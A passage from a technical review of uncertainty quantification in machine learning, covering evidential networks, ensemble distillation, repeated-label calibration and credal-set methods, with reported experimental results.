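Evidential networks can also be less accurate than ordinary classifiers. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) found that an evidential network with a ReLU and squared-error loss reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 points below an ordinary classifier. They attribute this to the vanishing gradient that Ye and colleagues found in regression. With a ReLU, the network learns nothing from an example if its raw outputs for that example are all negative.

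Pandey and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment, training an evidential network on four handwritten digits. It classified two correctly but assigned almost no evidence to the other two, and its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations. An ordinary classifier quickly learned all four.

Softplus and exponential functions only reduce the problem, because their slopes are still tiny for very negative outputs. Pandey and colleagues therefore add −ν × o to the loss, where o is the raw output for the correct class and ν is the vacuity, but only when o is negative. The term pushes o upward most strongly when there is no evidence and ν is 1, and less strongly as evidence accumulates.

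Most of the benefit on CIFAR-100 came from replacing the ReLU with softplus. Accuracy was 55.5% with a ReLU under a better loss, 75.6% with softplus, and 76.1% with softplus and the new term. The evidential baseline against which Tang and colleagues measured their accuracy gains was probably poorly trained. It reached 82.0% on CIFAR-10, whereas a plain softplus network with the same architecture reached 95.2% in the same experiments as the CIFAR-100 results.

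The new term matters much more when examples are scarce. With five training images for each of 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 49% to 77% for networks with an exponential function. In the same setting, the AUROC for detecting SVHN rose from 0.633 to 0.882 at one penalty weight. Pandey and colleagues computed this AUROC from the highest class probability, a first-order quantity, so it is weak evidence about the pseudo-count.

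They describe their subject as training dynamics, not the meaning or reliability of the uncertainty. Their results show that vacuity still depends on the weight of the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Without the penalty, nearly all CIFAR-100 test images had low vacuity. Raising its weight spread the images towards higher vacuity, although the training data had not changed. Users also set this weight separately for each dataset. Hofman and colleagues use 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

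These papers make evidential networks more accurate, less prone to stalled training and often better at ranking inputs. They don't answer the objection about size, because the argument from the mean applies to any loss that scores one label at a time, regardless of its derivation. Some practitioners accept this limitation. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), for example, which estimates relevance from users' clicks, uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep its distributions from collapsing, and defends the result as a useful heuristic.

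### Evidence in language models

To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) treats the largest logits as Dirichlet parameters, which requires no evidential training. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this method to models whose logits are hidden. It trains a smaller model to reproduce their answers and uses the smaller model's logits instead.

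Treating the total of the logits as a count is even harder to justify than treating the output of an evidential network as one, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With two candidate tokens, logits of 13 and 11 give the same probabilities as 3 and 1, so the ordinary training loss is the same whether the total is 24 or 4. The total may still correlate with familiarity, but the training loss does not require it to.

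Other researchers fine-tune a language model with an evidential loss on multiple-choice questions, treating the answer options as classes. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, tried to reproduce one such result with Llama3-8B, an open-weight model. The familiar data were four-option science questions, and the unfamiliar data included another science set, ARC-E. Nearly all ARC questions have four options, but the published code scored them as having five. Vacuity is K/S, so the extra class helped raise it for the unfamiliar questions only.

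With the correct number of classes, the AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.596 for a version of the loss that limits how much information the network keeps about each input, and from 0.855 to 0.546 for the standard loss. Both kept some of their ability to rank inputs when the questions were less similar. On mathematics problems, the corrected AUROC was 0.865 for the modified loss and 0.918 for the standard one. McNamara traced the five-class setting to an older codebase from which several projects had inherited it.

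### Giving the evidence its own labels

Text is useful for testing evidential methods because short strings repeat exactly and can be counted. Ge Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, used this to check a pseudo-count against a true count. Small networks predicted each character of *Moby-Dick* from the preceding eight. The training text had about a million characters and 511,526 different eight-character contexts, and Wang recorded how often each occurred.

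In the usual evidential design, the evidence determines both the class probabilities and the pseudo-count. With 48 possible characters and at least 1 in every Dirichlet parameter, a 99% prediction requires a pseudo-count of at least 4,700, so the network can't indicate that a nearly certain prediction rests on a single example. Wang removed this restriction by having the network output the mean probabilities m and the pseudo-count S separately, then setting the Dirichlet parameters to S × m.

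Wang also trained some of the networks on count labels, using an extra loss that compared log S with the logarithm of the context's true count plus a small constant. Wang withheld these labels for 20% of the contexts and tested the networks on those contexts. The correlations below are rank correlations that control for the prediction's confidence. Each matched pair is two contexts with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, one seen at most twice and the other at least 20 times.

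| Training loss | Count labels | Correlation of S with true count | Matched pairs ranked correctly | Next-character accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | No | 0.001 | 52% | 48.7% |
| Evidential loss | No | 0.001 | 53% | 44.5% |
| Ordinary log loss | Yes | 0.201 | 82% | 48.3% |
| Evidential loss | Yes | 0.022 | 58% | 44.1% |

Separating the outputs let the network represent a sharp prediction with little support, but the loss did not reward doing so in the right places. The ordinary log loss does not depend on S, while the evidential loss depends on it through the spread of the Dirichlet and the KL penalty, neither of which involves the number of times a context occurred. The usual design, with a single set of outputs, did no better, with a correlation of −0.036.

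Count labels did work, and the networks generalized to contexts whose counts they had never been given. The resulting vacuity detected contexts absent from the training text with an AUROC of 0.772, while the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions performed at chance. The evidential loss interfered with the count labels. In one run, Wang raised the weight on the counts until the correlation reached 0.133, but next-character accuracy fell to 33.6%.

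Even the successful networks ranked contexts by count better than they estimated the counts themselves. Most contexts are rare, so always guessing the same typical count gave a smaller average error on the log scale (0.304) than the networks did (0.575). The networks beat the constant guess only when the average gave more weight to common contexts.

The pseudo-count also predicted mistakes poorly. When Wang ranked predictions from least to most uncertain, errors fell near the end much more reliably with entropy than with vacuity. About 56% of the errors occurred on contexts the network had seen in training, often because several characters can follow the same string. The experiment used only very small networks and the text of one novel, but its pseudo-counts could be compared with a true count, which is rarely possible with datasets of photographs or robot states.

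## The case for learning from many models or repeated labels

One outcome per input can't show how far a predicted probability is from the true one. Some researchers therefore change the training data instead of the loss. They either train a network on the predictions of many other models, using the disagreement among those models as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, or collect several independent labels for the same input.

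### Distilling a whole ensemble

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of one or more others. The usual version uses an ensemble's average prediction as the training target. As *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) notes, this keeps the ensemble's total uncertainty but loses its diversity. For example, five members that all predict 50% have the same average as five whose predictions are spread evenly from 10% to 90%.

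Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, keep the members' predictions separate:

1. Train M networks on the labeled data.
2. Run them all on the training inputs and record M probability vectors for each input.
3. Train a new network to output the Dirichlet that makes those vectors most likely.

For one input, the loss in the last step is the average negative log density of the members' predictions:

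−[ln Γ(S) − Σ ln Γ(α_c) + (1/M) Σ Σ (α_c − 1) ln p_c].

Here Γ is the gamma function, S is the pseudo-count, p_c is a member's probability for class c, and the double sum runs over members and classes.

This loss determines the pseudo-count. If three members predict probabilities of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 for a class, the best-fitting Beta distribution has a pseudo-count of about 2,800. If they predict 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the pseudo-count is about 11. The impossibility argument doesn't apply because each input has several training targets, which are themselves probabilities.

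*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) does the same for numerical predictions, using a distribution that extends the normal-inverse-gamma to several outputs. Each ensemble member supplies a mean and an estimate of the noise. This removes the ambiguity in evidential regression, because the noise estimates determine the noise scale and the scatter of the means then determines ν.

On their own training images, the ensemble members put almost all the probability on the correct class, where an untrained network's Dirichlet has hardly any density. This makes training difficult, so Malinin and colleagues soften both the targets and the output at first, then gradually sharpen them. They found this essential for images.

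They distilled 100 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into one. The ensemble had an error rate of 6.2%, the distilled network 7.3% and a single ordinary network 8.0%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AUROC for detecting scenes from LSUN was 0.884 using the ensemble's mutual information, 0.838 using the distilled network's, and 0.756 using the entropy of a single network's predictions.

### Why the models disagree

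Since the loss accepts predictions from any collection of models, the meaning of the distilled spread depends on what made the models differ. Shen and colleagues compare three sources of randomness:

- **Ensemble distillation** trains 100 networks on the same data from different random starts.
- **Dropout distillation** trains one network and runs it 100 times on each input with dropout.
- **Bootstrap distillation**, their own proposal, trains 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training data.

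*Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distills about 100,000 networks sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior into a single network. There are too many to store, so the single network trains on them as the sampler produces them.

The coin shows how much the source matters. Suppose each model has a single parameter, the heads probability, and learns the frequency of heads in its training data exactly. The standard deviation among the models is then:

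| Source of disagreement | 9 heads in 10 | 9,000 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 0 | 0 |
| Random 80% subsets | 0.050 | 0.0015 |
| Bayesian belief, for comparison | 0.103 | 0.0030 |

Random starts make no difference here, because every model ends at 0.9. They produce disagreement in larger networks, but the coin example gives no reason to expect its size to depend on the amount of data. In dropout, the spread depends directly on how many parts the designer chooses to switch off. The random subsets give a spread that shrinks at the right rate but is half the right size, because any two 80% subsets share most of their data. The classical bootstrap draws as many examples as the dataset contains, with replacement, and would give spreads of 0.095 and 0.0030.

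### How distillation compares

Shen and colleagues tested these methods on two tasks. The first was distinguishing familiar images from those in SVHN, FashionMNIST and TinyImageNet and from artificially corrupted images, using mutual information. The table gives the AUROC averaged over those four datasets. The second was detecting the networks' misclassifications, using the highest class probability. Belief Matching is an evidential method that uses the averaged log loss with a KL penalty, and Fisher-EDL is a variant of Sensoy and colleagues' method with a reweighted squared error.

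| Method | Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | Own mistakes, CIFAR-10 | Own mistakes, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.949 | 0.902 | 0.857 | 65.4% |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.933 | 0.896 | 0.853 | 65.0% |
| Dropout distillation | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.844 | 61.0% |
| Belief Matching | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.826 | 54.3% |
| Sensoy and colleagues | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.849 | 62.9% |
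| Fisher-EDL | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.861 | 55.9% |

Shen and colleagues describe a clear advantage for distillation, but the advantage is small on CIFAR-10, and Fisher-EDL detects its own errors slightly better on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The error-detection comparison is not quite even, because Fisher-EDL makes many more errors on CIFAR-100 and some of them may be easy to detect.

The advantage is larger when models trained on CIFAR-100 have to detect unfamiliar images. Ensemble distillation averaged 0.757, compared with 0.706 for both Belief Matching and a reverse-KL prior network, and bootstrap distillation also did well. Dropout distillation averaged only 0.588 and scored 0.316 on corrupted images, which means it was usually more confident about them than about the originals. Distillation therefore helps only if the teachers disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

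Shen and colleagues provide better evidence for faithfulness. When they repeated their sample-size test with bootstrap distillation, the average mutual information fell steadily towards zero instead of staying almost constant. The coin example suggests that the mutual information could still be wrong by a constant factor.

These methods require much more computation for training. Ensemble and bootstrap distillation both use 100 trained teachers plus the final network, which then needs only one forward pass per prediction. Fewer teachers are possible, but bootstrap distillation detected unfamiliar images better as the number of teachers rose from 5 to 100, especially with CIFAR-100. Dropout distillation needs only one teacher.

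### Away from the distillation data

The distilled network learns the teachers' disagreement only at the inputs in its training set. For example, Malinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 100 small networks trained on three interlocking spirals of points. Near the spirals, the distilled network separated noise from lack of knowledge much as the ensemble did. Farther away, its epistemic uncertainty should have been high but was low in patches.

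They fixed this by adding a ring of distant points to the distillation data. These points needed no labels, because the ensemble supplied the targets. This is an improvement on prior networks, whose designers have to decide in advance which inputs count as unfamiliar. For a learned dynamics model, the designer could query the ensemble at any state and action, but would still have to choose those states, and the targets there would only be extrapolations from networks with no training data nearby.

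The targets are somewhat inaccurate even at the training inputs, because ensemble members agree more on images they trained on than on new ones. The Dirichlet may also be the wrong shape. On unfamiliar images, the network distilled from the CIFAR-10 ensemble was consistently more uncertain than the ensemble, though it still ranked inputs by uncertainty in much the same way. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the members' predictions form several clusters or a crescent, which a Dirichlet can cover only by spreading too widely. Credal ensembles keep a set of predictions instead of fitting a Dirichlet.

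### Two labels for the same input

Repeated labels provide information about the true probabilities without relying on teachers. Imagine three bags of coins that all look alike. In one bag every coin is fair. In another, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. In a third, the coins' heads probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Single tosses give 50% heads from every bag, but pairs of tosses differ:

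| Bag | Two heads | One of each | Two tails | Variance of the heads probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Spread evenly | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.083 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

A coin with heads probability θ lands heads on both of two flips with probability θ², so the share of coins in a bag that land heads twice is the average of θ². Subtracting the square of the average θ, which is 0.25 here, gives the variance of θ. For the evenly spread bag, the standard deviation of θ is 0.289, the same as for the newcomer's Beta(1, 1) belief.

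*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast, and it makes this same prediction for many X-rays. The X-rays may all be ambiguous, or half may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart. As with the coins, a second doctor's independent opinion on each X-ray would distinguish these two possibilities.

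### Higher-order calibration

Ordinary calibration requires that, among inputs given a 50% prediction, half have the predicted outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues extend this to second-order predictors, which output a distribution over first-order predictions. They group the inputs that receive the same output. Each input in a group has its own true outcome probabilities, and the predictor is higher-order calibrated if, in every group, the predicted distribution matches the distribution of those true probabilities.

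Suppose half the X-rays in a group come from patients with a 0.9 chance of needing a cast and half from patients with a 0.1 chance. A higher-order calibrated model would put equal weight on 0.9 and 0.1. Its total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is expected entropy and 0.368 is mutual information. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, for such a model, the expected entropy equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty in the group, and the mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to their mean. Their proof makes no assumptions about how the data are generated.

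However, the guarantee concerns group averages. A model that gave the whole population's distribution as its output for every X-ray would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which patient needs a second look. "Epistemic" uncertainty here means the variation among inputs that the model treats alike. A better model or another measured feature might remove it, while more examples of the same kind might not.

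Nobody observes the true probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker version that uses k independent labels per input. The model predicts how those k labels will turn out, for example how many of k doctors will recommend a cast. For two outcomes, this determines the first k moments of the true distribution, which are the averages of θ, θ², ..., θᵏ. As with pairs, this works because i labels all come up heads with probability θⁱ.

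With two labels per input (k = 2), the model learns the mean and variance of θ but not the shape of its distribution. Suppose θ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability in one group of inputs, while in another it is 0.275 in 64% of cases and 0.9 in the rest. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in each. With three labels per input, the groups differ slightly, as all three labels are positive in 26.0% of cases in the first group and 27.6% in the second.

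The number of labels needed per input depends on the uncertainty measure. Two are enough for the variance-like measure 4θ(1−θ), because it involves no power of θ above θ². Entropy requires more. When the goal is to recover the whole distribution, the extra error is at most K/(2√k), where K is the number of classes and k is the number of labels per input. With two classes and 100 labels per input, this bound is 0.1 on a distance scale that runs from 0 to 2.

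The number of inputs needed can also be very large. Ahdritz and colleagues' bound gives a number that is enough to bring the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With two labels per input, that number is about 1,000 inputs in each group for two classes and about 8,200 for ten classes. With ten classes and ten labels per input, it is almost 13 million. These are worst-case guarantees, so far fewer inputs may be enough in practice.

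In their main experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues started with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and sorted images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. Their human labels came from CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They used half the images to estimate the distribution in each group and the other half to test it. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k grew, with a significant gain beyond k = 2. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly easy for people to classify but unusual, such as objects at odd angles. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

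### Predicting pairs

The case k = 2 comes from Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a network on pairs of labels with the ordinary log loss. It predicts the first label from the input, then the second from the input and the first label. If the network has the true probabilities, the first label gives no extra information about the second. They compare using the first label to copying from a neighbor, which helps only a student who doesn't already know the answer.

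For an answer y, the epistemic variance is

p(y) × [p(y again, given y) − p(y)].

For the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins, a first head guarantees a second, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For the evenly spread bag, a first head raises the chance of a second to 2/3, so the variance is about 0.083. For the fair coins, the variance is 0. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network's predictions of pairs are calibrated exactly when its means and variances are calibrated in the sense above. Log loss is strictly proper for pairs, so training with it rewards the correct variance as well as the correct mean.

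They tested this on CIFAR-10H, after pretraining on images with three labels each. They compared the variance each method predicted with the actual squared gap between its predictions and the proportions of human labels. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. SNGP is a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
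|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Sensoy and colleagues | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

This experiment tests the size of the uncertainty as well as the ranking, and pair prediction does far better than the other methods. It also shows a problem with distilling ensembles. The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its spread didn't change, because the members made similar mistakes. A network that distilled this ensemble perfectly would underestimate its error by a factor of almost four on the first task and more than ten on the second.

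However, pair prediction can fail on small samples. Suppose a network is trained on five pairs of flips of one coin, four of them double heads and one mixed. The frequency of double heads is 0.8 and that of heads is 0.9, so a network that fits the data perfectly gives an estimated variance of 0.8 − 0.9² = −0.01, which is impossible. Johnson and colleagues saw negative variances when their networks overfitted, and added a penalty to discourage them. Training on pairs therefore doesn't by itself make a network account for having only ten flips of a coin to learn from.

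A separate calibration set of label pairs can correct for this. Let q be the predicted probability of heads and θ the true one. For two independent labels, coded 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages exactly (θ − q)². If θ is 0.7 and q is 0.6, the average is 0.01. A single squared residual would average 0.22 because it includes label noise. Johnson and colleagues divide these products by the predicted variances, subject to a minimum, and average the results. An upper confidence bound on that average gives a factor for scaling the variances.

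The resulting intervals are valid for any two-class model and any true probabilities, but they are wide. With a scaled variance of 0.0025, the 95% interval is q ± 0.22, compared with ± 0.10 if the errors were Gaussian. The 95% applies to inputs drawn at random from the same source as the calibration set, so the intervals could all be wrong in a region where inputs are rare.

### Where a second label could come from

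Ahdritz and colleagues suggest collecting repeated labels by asking several annotators, or by sampling repeatedly from a large model when distilling it into a smaller one. They acknowledge that many datasets can't have repeated labels, since a patient, for example, has only one health outcome. Physical systems have a similar problem, because getting a second label for a robot's dynamics model requires returning the robot to exactly the same state, taking the same action and recording where it ends up.

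Returning only approximately to the same starting state would distort the estimate of the noise variance. When the starting states are identical, half the average squared difference between two outcomes equals that variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm but the mismatch in starting states shifts the outcome by 2 cm, the estimate is 3 cm² instead of 1 cm². The model's designer would then attribute some of the model's error to chance.

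A simulator can supply repeated labels because it can restore a saved state exactly and run it again with new random noise. Johnson and colleagues simulated a frozen lake with an unsafe patch in a random place. An agent can reach its goal sooner by crossing the lake, but it has to avoid the patch. They trained a network on pairs of expert routes, with the patch in the same place for both routes in a pair. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the network was shown it only half the time. To check a route, the method divides the network's probability for that route by its probability after seeing another expert take the same route. If a route across the lake has a probability of 0.1, which rises to 0.2 once an expert has taken it, the ratio is 0.5. By their theorem, the chance that no expert would take the route is then at most one half. They accepted only routes with a ratio within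 0.05 of 1. The accepted routes could still cross the lake when the patch was visible, but went around it when the patch was hidden.

This worked because both routes in each pair came from a lake with the same unsafe patch. If the simulator had moved the patch between the two runs, the network would have learned to treat its location as random. Anyone who applies the method to a robot must likewise choose whether to hold friction, payload and wear fixed between the two runs, because uncertainty about a factor can count as epistemic only if the factor stays fixed, and otherwise counts as aleatoric. The labels also describe only the simulator, so agreement between pairs doesn't show how closely the simulator matches the real robot.

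## The case for sets of distributions

A second-order distribution must specify how much more plausible one probability of heads is than another, even for someone who has never seen the coin. A credal set only separates plausible values from implausible ones. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* that a distribution always adds assumptions beyond this separation, and they give this as a reason to prefer sets for representing ignorance.

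The flat belief Beta(1, 1) shows how those assumptions can affect the answer. It gives a 50% chance that the heads probability θ is below 0.5. The chance of two heads in a row, θ², is below 0.25 exactly when θ is below 0.5, so the same belief gives that a 50% chance too. A belief spread evenly over θ² would instead give it a 25% chance. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no reason to prefer either belief. A set of distributions avoids the choice, because allowing θ to be anywhere from 0 to 1 also allows θ² to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

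But a set also discards weights that may be informative. Suppose nine members of an ensemble predict 0.9 and one predicts 0.1. The set runs from 0.1 to 0.9, as it would if five members predicted each value. The standard deviation, however, is 0.24 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. A single badly trained network can therefore determine the width of the set.

### Lower and upper probabilities

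The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. If the set contains only one distribution, the lower and upper probabilities are equal.

Suppose three networks classify the same photograph:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
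| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower to upper | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Two common methods turn these predictions into a credal set. The convex hull contains all weighted averages of the predictions, which form a triangle with the three predictions at its corners. The interval box contains every distribution that fits the ranges in the last row. The box always includes the hull, and here it is larger. For example, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) fits all three ranges, but no weighted average of the predictions produces it. Only network 2 gives cat a probability as low as 0.5, so an average with 0.5 for cat must put all its weight on network 2, which gives dog 0.4 rather than 0.2.

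Löhr and colleagues use the box because it makes the later calculations easier, and acknowledge that it is larger than necessary. In this example, the hull and the box have the same lower and upper probabilities for every event, so these bounds alone can't distinguish them. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, raise this as a general problem for measures that use only lower and upper probabilities.

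### Relative likelihood

Neither construction justifies using these three networks to define what is plausible. A criterion based on relative likelihood divides the probability of the observed data under each candidate by their probability under the best-fitting candidate, and keeps every candidate whose ratio reaches a chosen cutoff. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, the best-fitting heads probability is 0.9. A cutoff of 0.15 then includes a heads probability of 0.7, which has a relative likelihood of 0.31, but excludes 0.5, which has a relative likelihood of 0.025.

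| Tosses seen | Set with cutoff 0.15 | Set with cutoff 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 9 heads in 10 | 0.63 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| 900 heads in 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.897 to 0.903 |

The sets shrink in line with the square-root rule. The method needs no prior, but someone has to choose the cutoff, which has a large effect on the width of the sets.

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) use Wilks' theorem, a classical result about likelihood ratios in large samples, to relate the cutoff to confidence levels. For a coin, a cutoff of 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence interval, while a cutoff of 0.95 gives about a 25% interval. For a fixed cutoff, the level falls as the number of unknown probabilities grows. At 0.15, the set contains the full true distribution about 85% of the time with three classes and 8% with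 ten, before any enlargement to a box. Large neural networks generally don't meet the theorem's conditions, so a cutoff has no known confidence level for them.

The same paper shows how a set can change a decision. A simulated car must reach a goal on a grid. The short route crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, for a total risk of 27%. A longer detour is safe. The planner has only a record of past visits to each cell, and its objective is to minimize the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes.

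After eight visits to a hazard cell without a crash, the best-fitting crash probability is zero, but the upper probability with a cutoff of 0.15 is 0.21. After twenty such visits, the upper probability is 0.09. A planner that used the best-fitting values drove through the hazards as long as the record contained no crashes. Another planner had the same aim but assumed the worst case in each set, and it never crashed, however many visits the record contained.

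This caution adds up over a route, which also matters when verification tools use sets of transition probabilities. An ordinary cell with 1,000 safe visits still has an upper crash probability of 0.0019, so the worst-case risk over the detour's 25 ordinary cells reaches 4.6%. With far fewer visits, the detour would look dangerous too. The planner also had an advantage over a neural network because it kept a separate count for every cell.

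### What sets the width in a neural network

Nobody can list every network whose relative likelihood exceeds a cutoff. Practical methods either approximate that set or build a credal set in some other way:

| Construction | What sets the width | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Credal ensemble | Disagreement among trained networks | One per member |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | A likelihood cutoff and the variety of the members | One per member |
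| Interval network | Half-lengths learned from labels | One |
| Random-set network | Probability assigned to groups of classes | One |
| Decalibration | Shifts of one model's outputs within a likelihood cutoff | One |
| Local likelihood | A weighted count of similar training examples | One, plus a comparison with stored examples |
| Conformalized set | Errors on calibration data | As many as the underlying model needs |

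**Ensembles.** The credal wrapper, the simplest credal ensemble, takes the lowest and highest probability that its members predict for each class and forms a box from these ranges. Adding members can widen the box but never narrow it. Another version discards the members farthest from the average and takes the convex hull of the remaining predictions. As with distilled ensembles, the width of the resulting set need not reflect the amount of data.

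Löhr and colleagues (2025) use relative likelihood to train an ensemble. They train one network to fit the data as well as possible, then train others and stop each when its relative likelihood reaches an assigned value between the cutoff and 1. To keep the networks from ending up alike, they start each one nearly certain of some class and vary the class across networks. The initial set therefore covers almost every distribution, and it shrinks as the networks learn. The final set is still an approximation because it comes from a limited number of networks, 20 in their experiments.

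**Interval networks.** *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (Tolloso and Bacciu, 2025) describes a last layer that outputs a midpoint and a half-length for each class, which give a lower and an upper logit. The layer computes a class's lower probability by applying a softmax to that class's lower logit and the other classes' upper logits. For the upper probability, it uses the class's upper logit and the other classes' lower logits. For example, if three classes have midpoints of 1, 0 and 0, and all half-lengths are 0.5, the top class gets an interval from 0.33 to 0.79. If the half-lengths are zero, both bounds equal the ordinary softmax probability, 0.58.

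Tolloso and Bacciu tested the layer on graphs, where the task was to detect nodes from classes absent in training. On the Chameleon graph, the layer's epistemic uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.295 for a credal ensemble. On the Coauthor graph, the ensemble did better, with 0.937 compared with 0.507 for the layer. A single interval network needs one pass, but the version that Löhr and colleagues tested in 2025 is an ensemble of these networks and needs several.

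**Random-set networks.** *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops networks that can assign probability to a group of classes without dividing it among the members. They predict a belief function, which gives the lower probability of each group. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question. If the network assigns 0.1 to answer B alone, 0.1 to C alone and 0.8 to "B or C", the lower probability of C is the 0.1 assigned to C alone. Its upper probability is 0.9, because the 0.8 could also belong to C.

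With ten classes there are 1,013 groups of two or more, so Manchingal uses only some of them. The network's raw values may also add up to more than 1 and need rescaling. If "B or C" and A both have a raw value of 0.6, the width for C is 0.5 after rescaling. Raising the raw value for A to 0.9 reduces the width for C to 0.4, as Achara and colleagues show, although no raw value involving C has changed.

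In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) start with one trained classifier. For each class, they add a constant to its logit on every training example and find the largest and smallest constants that keep the relative likelihood at or above the cutoff. Adding these two constants to the class's logit for a new input gives that class's interval. This requires no retraining, so it works even on large pretrained models. On CIFAR-10, training took 36 minutes in total, compared with almost six hours for a credal ensemble of ten models.

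However, these intervals contain no information beyond the first-order prediction. Adding t to the logit of a class with probability p changes the probability to p × eᵗ/(p × eᵗ + 1 − p) for any input. Two inputs with the same class probabilities therefore get the same set. Suppose a dataset again contains 10,000 tosses of one coin and 10 of another, each with 90% heads. With a cutoff of 0.15, decalibration gives both coins an interval of about 0.894 to 0.906. That is right for the first coin, but the second coin's interval should be 0.63 to 0.99 because it was tossed only ten times.

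**Local likelihood.** The method in the 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues can distinguish the two coins. It gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1, based on how similar the network's internal features for that example are to those for the new input. The weights of the examples in a class add up to that class's evidence. The method then applies relative likelihood as if these sums were counts of tosses. Far from the training data, the total evidence approaches zero and the set expands to include every distribution.

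As Löhr and colleagues corrupted images of blood cells more severely, accuracy fell and these sets grew substantially, while the rival methods' sets barely grew.

**Conformalized sets.** Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to choose the width of a credal set. Suppose a designer has 99 calibration inputs with known label distributions. The designer measures the distance between the predicted and known distributions for each input and takes the 90th smallest. The credal set for a new input contains every distribution within that distance of the prediction. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the set contains its true distribution with at least 90% probability.

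This coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the model's sets will be large. But like the guarantee for the intervals that Johnson and colleagues calibrate on pairs of labels, it holds only on average over inputs. The method also requires label distributions, such as the votes of many annotators, which is why Löhr and colleagues left it out of their 2025 comparison.

### Measuring the size of a set

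To rank inputs by uncertainty, a system must reduce each set to a number. One option is its volume, but Löhr and colleagues (2025) object that volume is hard to compute and unintuitive in high dimensions. With ten classes, halving a set in every direction divides its volume by 512. Volume can also be zero for a set that contains very different distributions. With cat, dog and fox as the classes, the line from "certainly cat" to "certainly dog" has no area, even though it includes every division of the probability between cat and dog.

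The entropy difference, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. However, it depends on where the set lies. With two classes, the score is 0.029 bits if the probability of one class ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.722 bits if it ranges from 0.8 to 1, although both intervals have a width of 0.2. With three classes, the line from the uniform distribution to certainty in one class gets the same score as the set of all distributions.

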